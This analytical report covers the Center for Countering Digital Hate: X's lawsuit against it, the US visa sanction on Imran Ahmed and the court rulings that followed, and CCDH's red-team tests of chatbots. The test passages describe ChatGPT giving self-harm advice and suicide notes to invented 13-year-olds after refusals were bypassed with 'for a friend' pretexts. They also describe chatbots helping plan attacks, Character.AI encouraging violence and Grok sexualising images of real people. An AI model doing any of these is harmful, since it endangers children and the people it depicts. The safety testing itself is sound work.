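CCDH's planning notes on "kill Musk's Twitter", which leaked in October 2024 while the appeal was pending, support X Corp's accusation that CCDH wanted to harm its business. They also make CCDH look much more like a campaign against one company than a neutral monitor. They probably would not have saved the lawsuit, because Breyer's ruling depended on what caused X Corp's losses and on what CCDH could foresee in 2019, and notes written in 2024 are weak evidence of either. Persuading advertisers to leave a platform is also generally lawful.

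### The visa sanction

The Jordan inquiry had demanded documents from CCDH. The executive branch went much further on 23 December 2025 and imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a French former EU commissioner (Reuters, *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed*, 2025). The government accused the five of working to censor speech or unfairly targeting American technology companies with burdensome regulation.

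A visa ban keeps people abroad from entering the country, but Ahmed already lived in Washington as a permanent resident, or "green card" holder. He needed no visa and instead faced the threat of deportation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, relied on a provision covering non-citizens whose presence or activities could have serious adverse consequences for American foreign policy. The provision normally protects people from deportation over lawful statements and associations, but the secretary can override that protection by personally finding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

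Rubio's reasons concerned Ahmed's lobbying and advocacy. *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), on CCDH's website, quotes a later court order as saying Rubio determined that making Ahmed deportable was necessary to protect American "freedom of expression". The government has an argument, since CCDH had promoted Britain's Online Safety Bill, and foreign rules can affect what Americans read if a company applies the same policy everywhere. But asking lawmakers to regulate companies is a basic form of political speech, and permanent residents have First Amendment rights too.

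Ahmed sued Rubio and other officials in Manhattan on 24 December. Shortly after midnight, Judge Vernon Broderick barred the government from arresting or detaining him while the case proceeded, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). The order also barred officials from moving him out of the district if they already had him in custody. Ahmed says his wife and child are US citizens.

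The case then went to Judge Loretta Preska. In early January she kept the restraining order in place but told the parties to prepare to discuss whether her court had jurisdiction and how long Ahmed intended to stay in New York, according to court records published by Inner City Press (2026). She also wanted to know what steps the government had taken to remove him and others under similar sanctions.

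### The 2026 rulings

In July 2026 two courts issued rulings with opposite implications for Ahmed. In Washington, Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the wider State Department policy, which allowed officials to deport foreigners who studied online disinformation and hate speech, or deny them visas. A coalition of researchers had challenged the policy and was likely to show that it unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints and for work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. The ruling was preliminary, but it addressed the substance of the government's position.

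The other case involved Mohsen Mahdawi, a Palestinian activist and permanent resident. Immigration agents arrested him at his citizenship interview in Vermont, and a federal judge there released him in April 2025. On 21 July 2026 the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial judges in New York and Vermont, held that the judge had lacked jurisdiction and that the case belonged in immigration court (Sundaram, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*). Immigration courts are part of the Justice Department. A person who loses there can eventually take constitutional arguments to a federal appeals court, but may spend months in detention first.

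Preska dismissed Ahmed's lawsuit on 8 September. According to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026), she wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that the recent appellate decision left her without jurisdiction over his free speech and due process claims. She therefore did not decide whether the government may deport Ahmed for his advocacy. Her remark that Rubio had invoked free speech "without a hint of irony" has no legal force. Boasberg's ruling did not help Ahmed because it did not bind Preska or settle whether she could hear an individual's challenge to deportation.

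Preska left the restraining order in force for five business days, until 15 September, so that Ahmed could appeal. CCDH said it had asked her to extend this protection. It is unclear whether she did, or whether Ahmed has appealed.

Responding to the dismissal, Ahmed said the government was punishing him for holding technology executives such as Musk to account, and cited CCDH's research on sexualised images made by Musk's chatbot, Grok. Sarah K's post contains no evidence that Musk or any company asked for the sanction.

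Another case could reopen the route that Preska found closed. In October 2026 Mahmoud Khalil, a former Columbia student, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal trial courts can hear constitutional challenges to immigration detention, according to Law360's *Khalil Asks Justices To Review His Right To Habeas*. His petition concerns habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, so a win for Khalil would most clearly help Ahmed if the government detained Ahmed.

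## From social media to generative AI

By August 2023, a month after X Corp sued it, CCDH was testing generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Its report that month covered AI tools that produced harmful eating disorder content. In 2024, *Fake Image Factories* covered image generators and elections, and CCDH also tested voice-cloning tools.

AI took longer to become CCDH's main subject. As late as August 2025, the standard description of CCDH in a report on ChatGPT named only social media companies as a threat to rights. By May 2026, the emphasis had changed. Laura Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, gave a presentation to European online safety specialists that put three AI studies first and listed research on TikTok and YouTube under "Other CCDH Research".

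### Ahmed's case against AI companies

In early remarks quoted by Nieman Lab, Ahmed argued that social media already let people send a message to a billion others for free, and that AI removes the only remaining cost, that of producing the message. He called the result "the thermonuclear age of disinformation". His point about production costs is sound, but cheap falsehoods still have to reach an audience, and his argument does not show that AI makes people more likely to believe them.

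By 2025 he was talking more about what chatbots do to the people who use them. In a foreword to that year's ChatGPT report, he wrote that the chatbot's failures "aren't random bugs" but design features of a system meant to flatter users and create an emotional connection. In an October statement reproduced by Patient Safety Learning (2025), he said that without oversight, AI companies would "continue to trade safety for engagement". CCDH had made the same complaint about social media feeds in its STAR framework, and now adds that chatbots are riskier for children than feeds because children talk to them and come to trust them.

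The charge of deliberate design is hard to prove from a chatbot's replies. A company may train a model to be agreeable because users prefer agreeable answers, without wanting the model to help a child come to harm.

### ChatGPT and the invented teenagers

In CCDH's chatbot tests, researchers pose as a particular kind of user, send a fixed list of prompts and classify the replies. They then publish the share of replies they judged harmful.

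For CCDH's *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each with the details of an invented 13-year-old in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but it did not ask for evidence of this at sign-up.

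The researchers had 20 prompts for each account and up to two hours to work through them. They also used some of ChatGPT's suggestions about what to ask next. When it refused a request, they found they could easily get round the refusal by saying that the answer was for a friend or a presentation. Bridget's account received advice on self-harm within two minutes and suicide notes within 72. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that the Associated Press had reviewed more than three hours of the conversations.

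Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so CCDH also ran a larger test. Researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's developer interface, which lets other programs query a model. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. The rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse and 44% for suicide and self-harm. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

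A reply counted as harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", which is a broad test. Some prompts were requests for things no child should be given, such as a diet plan that included days without food. Others were questions a health website might answer, such as whether skin-picking delays healing or steroids make people taller.

The choice of prompts largely determined the result. All 638 harmful replies through the developer interface came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Those 36 drew harmful replies 89% of the time on average, while the other 24 drew none in 20 attempts each. Repeating the prompts showed that the harmful replies were not flukes, but it did not make the list more typical of what teenagers ask, so a different list could have produced a very different rate. The results also contradict Ahmed's remark, quoted in The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s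 alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*, that there were "practically no guardrails".

ChatGPT had a registered age for each of the three accounts. The 1,200 replies came from requests sent through the developer interface, and the report describes no age attached to those requests, apart from one prompt that mentioned a 13-year-old. The 53% figure therefore does not measure how ChatGPT treats users it has been told are children.

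CCDH can answer that the app did worse, since 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply in its conversations, compared with 36 through the developer interface. CCDH had tried to match the two models and suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make it more compliant. The tests were not quite equivalent, because the researchers could argue with a refusal in the app. Still, the result is good evidence that testing through the developer interface did not exaggerate the problem.

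OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

### The GPT-5 retest

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and said it was safer. CCDH tested it against the older GPT-4o and published the results that October as *The Illusion of AI Safety*. GPT-5 gave harmful replies in 63 of 120 cases (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%), according to Futurism. Ahmed said OpenAI had delivered "an 'upgrade' that generates even more potential harm".

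The sample was too small to establish that. If we treat the replies as independent, the difference of nine percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be chance. CCDH's earlier result also weakens the claim, because a version of GPT-4o scored 53% in *Fake Friend*, the same as GPT-5 in the retest. Kaun's slides nevertheless give 43% as the *Fake Friend* result, which makes the two reports look like a before-and-after comparison.

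The models differed much more clearly in how often they suggested follow-ups. In the retest, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and it supports Ahmed's argument about engagement better than the harm figures do. The comparison still depends on the model version, because *Fake Friend* had earlier found such suggestions in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful replies.

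OpenAI objected that CCDH had not tested the latest version of ChatGPT. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says that on 3 October it deployed an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI measured this reduction itself, against its own standard. The reduction does not contradict CCDH's result, which describes the model before the update.

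### Chatbots and planned violence

CCDH worked with the broadcaster CNN on its next large test, *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios during November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school attacks, political assassinations and bombings. The researchers first signalled violent intent, then asked about targets and weapons. Because this made the purpose of the questions clearer, the replies are easier to judge than some of those in *Fake Friend*.

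About three-quarters of all the replies gave some assistance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that copies CCDH's key findings, gives refusal rates of 68% for Anthropic's Claude and 54% for Snapchat's My AI, the two most cautious systems. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its replies. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

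CCDH said in its headline that eight in ten chatbots help users to plan violent attacks. It counted a chatbot among the eight if it assisted in more than half of its replies. My AI was a few points below that threshold, and even Claude did not refuse every time. Ahmed said in a statement quoted by CTech that the most popular chatbots "become willing partners" in an attack. That describes Character.AI's seven replies fairly well, but most of the others supplied information without endorsing the plan.

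The most useful result is that assistance rates differed widely among the ten chatbots, even though all faced the same scenarios, so the failures were avoidable with existing technology. Kaun drew this conclusion in her slides and added that most companies "just choose not to use" the safeguards. The test supports the first claim better than the second because it measured the chatbots' behavior but not the reasons for it. It also did not measure how often more cautious chatbots refuse innocent questions about public buildings.

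According to Better Internet for Kids' notes on Kaun's presentation, *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI told CCDH that they were constantly improving their safety features. CCDH also took Ahmed's inclusion on the US visa ban list as a sign that the companies cared, but this is speculation.

### From a test to real use

A harmful-response rate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a dangerous question. It does not show how many people ask such questions, how many act on the answers, or whether they could have found the same information with a search engine.

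CCDH replied partly by pointing to the scale of use. *Fake Friend* cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion, a category that included general chatbots. Ahmed argued in the foreword that the failures were too easy to reproduce for companies to dismiss as "rare misuse". Both points justify testing, since even a rare request will come up often among hundreds of millions of users, but neither makes 53% an estimate of how often teenagers receive harmful advice.

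Kaun also pointed to two attacks. A Finnish teenager reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three classmates in May 2025. In Canada, OpenAI staff flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge for possible violence, and the company banned the account without telling the police. Months later the user allegedly killed eight people and injured 25. The Finnish case is directly relevant to *Killer Apps*, but the Canadian one, as Kaun described it, is more about OpenAI's failure to alert the police than about what its chatbot said.

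Companies replace their models every few months, so a published rate soon describes an old product. CCDH said in May 2026 that it would keep testing new models as they appeared, including GPT-6.

### The Grok estimate

CCDH's study of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, avoids much of this difficulty because it measured what real users produced. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results. Outside checks on the findings are especially important because xAI also owns X, which was still suing CCDH.

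CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. CCDH scaled up each count by dividing it by 20,000 and multiplying by the total number of images, which it put at about 4.6 million. Its published estimates imply a more exact total of about 4,621,000.

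| Category | In the sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65.0% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about 19,000 to 28,000 |

The sampling range, which CCDH did not calculate itself, accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It is narrow for the estimate of three million because the sample was large. It is much wider for the estimate for children, which depends on 101 images, each representing about 231 on X.

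Classification errors matter more for the larger figure. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95%, a measure that accounts for both images wrongly included and images wrongly missed. The estimate would be unaffected if the two kinds of error cancelled out, but if all the errors went one way, the true total could be as low as 2.7 million or as high as 3.3 million.

According to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach picture could therefore qualify. Whether CCDH counted a person as a child depended on how old they looked, so AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) described images that "appear to depict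 children".

CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the users' prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The figure of three million images is therefore not a count of victims. Ahmed went further than his data when he called the episode "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls", although the many complaints from women whose pictures users had altered show that abuse was widespread.

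Two other studies found sexualised images on a broadly similar scale. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues used separate data and two AI models, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% (1.8 million) of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), based on more than 20,000 images, found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43%, close to the newspaper's figure. CCDH's figure of 65% is higher partly because it included men and children as well as women.

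The estimate for children has less support. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes 18-year-olds, and it is unclear from the finding whether the images were sexualised.

X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, X had restricted Grok's image tool on its platform to paying users on 8 January and said the following week that it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that CCDH found 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample still accessible on 15 January.

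### What Ahmed wants from companies and lawmakers

*Fake Friend* asked OpenAI to enforce its own rules and introduce meaningful age restrictions. It also asked lawmakers to apply the STAR principles to AI. Companies would have to publish assessments of the risks to children, which independent experts could audit, and report regularly on harmful prompts, safety failures and users' ages. Researchers would get access to model outputs and records of internal safety tests. Data on harmful prompts would fill the largest gap in CCDH's studies, because only the companies can count how often people send them.

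CCDH wants European regulators to use existing laws. It urged them to act on GPT-5 under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). In slides, Kaun asks the EU to confirm that the Digital Services Act covers all chatbots and to treat the largest as very large search engines, a class with stricter duties. CCDH also wants the 2027 review of the law to give chatbots their own category.

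The reports may have added to the pressure on the companies, but nothing shows that they caused any particular change. OpenAI introduced protections for teenagers after *Fake Friend*, but also after the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company. The October update to GPT-5 followed work that OpenAI says it had announced when it launched the model. X acted on Grok two weeks before CCDH's estimate, and the British government was already pressing it to comply with the law, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* notes.

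Ahmed took his argument to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, at a hearing on the risks of AI that lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent witnesses. One of the ten bills under discussion would impose a penalty of $25,000 per instance for selling an AI model without outside validation or a way for a human to shut it down, according to Rijo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills* (2026).

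CCDH's summary of his testimony in *Media Monitor* (2026) says he supported AI safety measures and argued that the companies' promises were not enough. It does not name a bill. As evidence, it cites the finding that eight in ten chatbots helped plan attacks, and a test in which a new OpenAI model did worse than the company had claimed. That test is most likely the GPT-5 retest, which was a year old by then and is the weakest of CCDH's AI findings.

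Ahmed has no known public position on whether humans could lose control of AI systems or whether AI could cause human extinction. The hearing was an obvious occasion to state one. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that it followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, and that the scheduled witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned publicly about the technology. CCDH's summary mentions neither loss of control nor extinction. The notes of Kaun's presentation in May of that year describe CCDH's research as focused on "the harms that are happening now".
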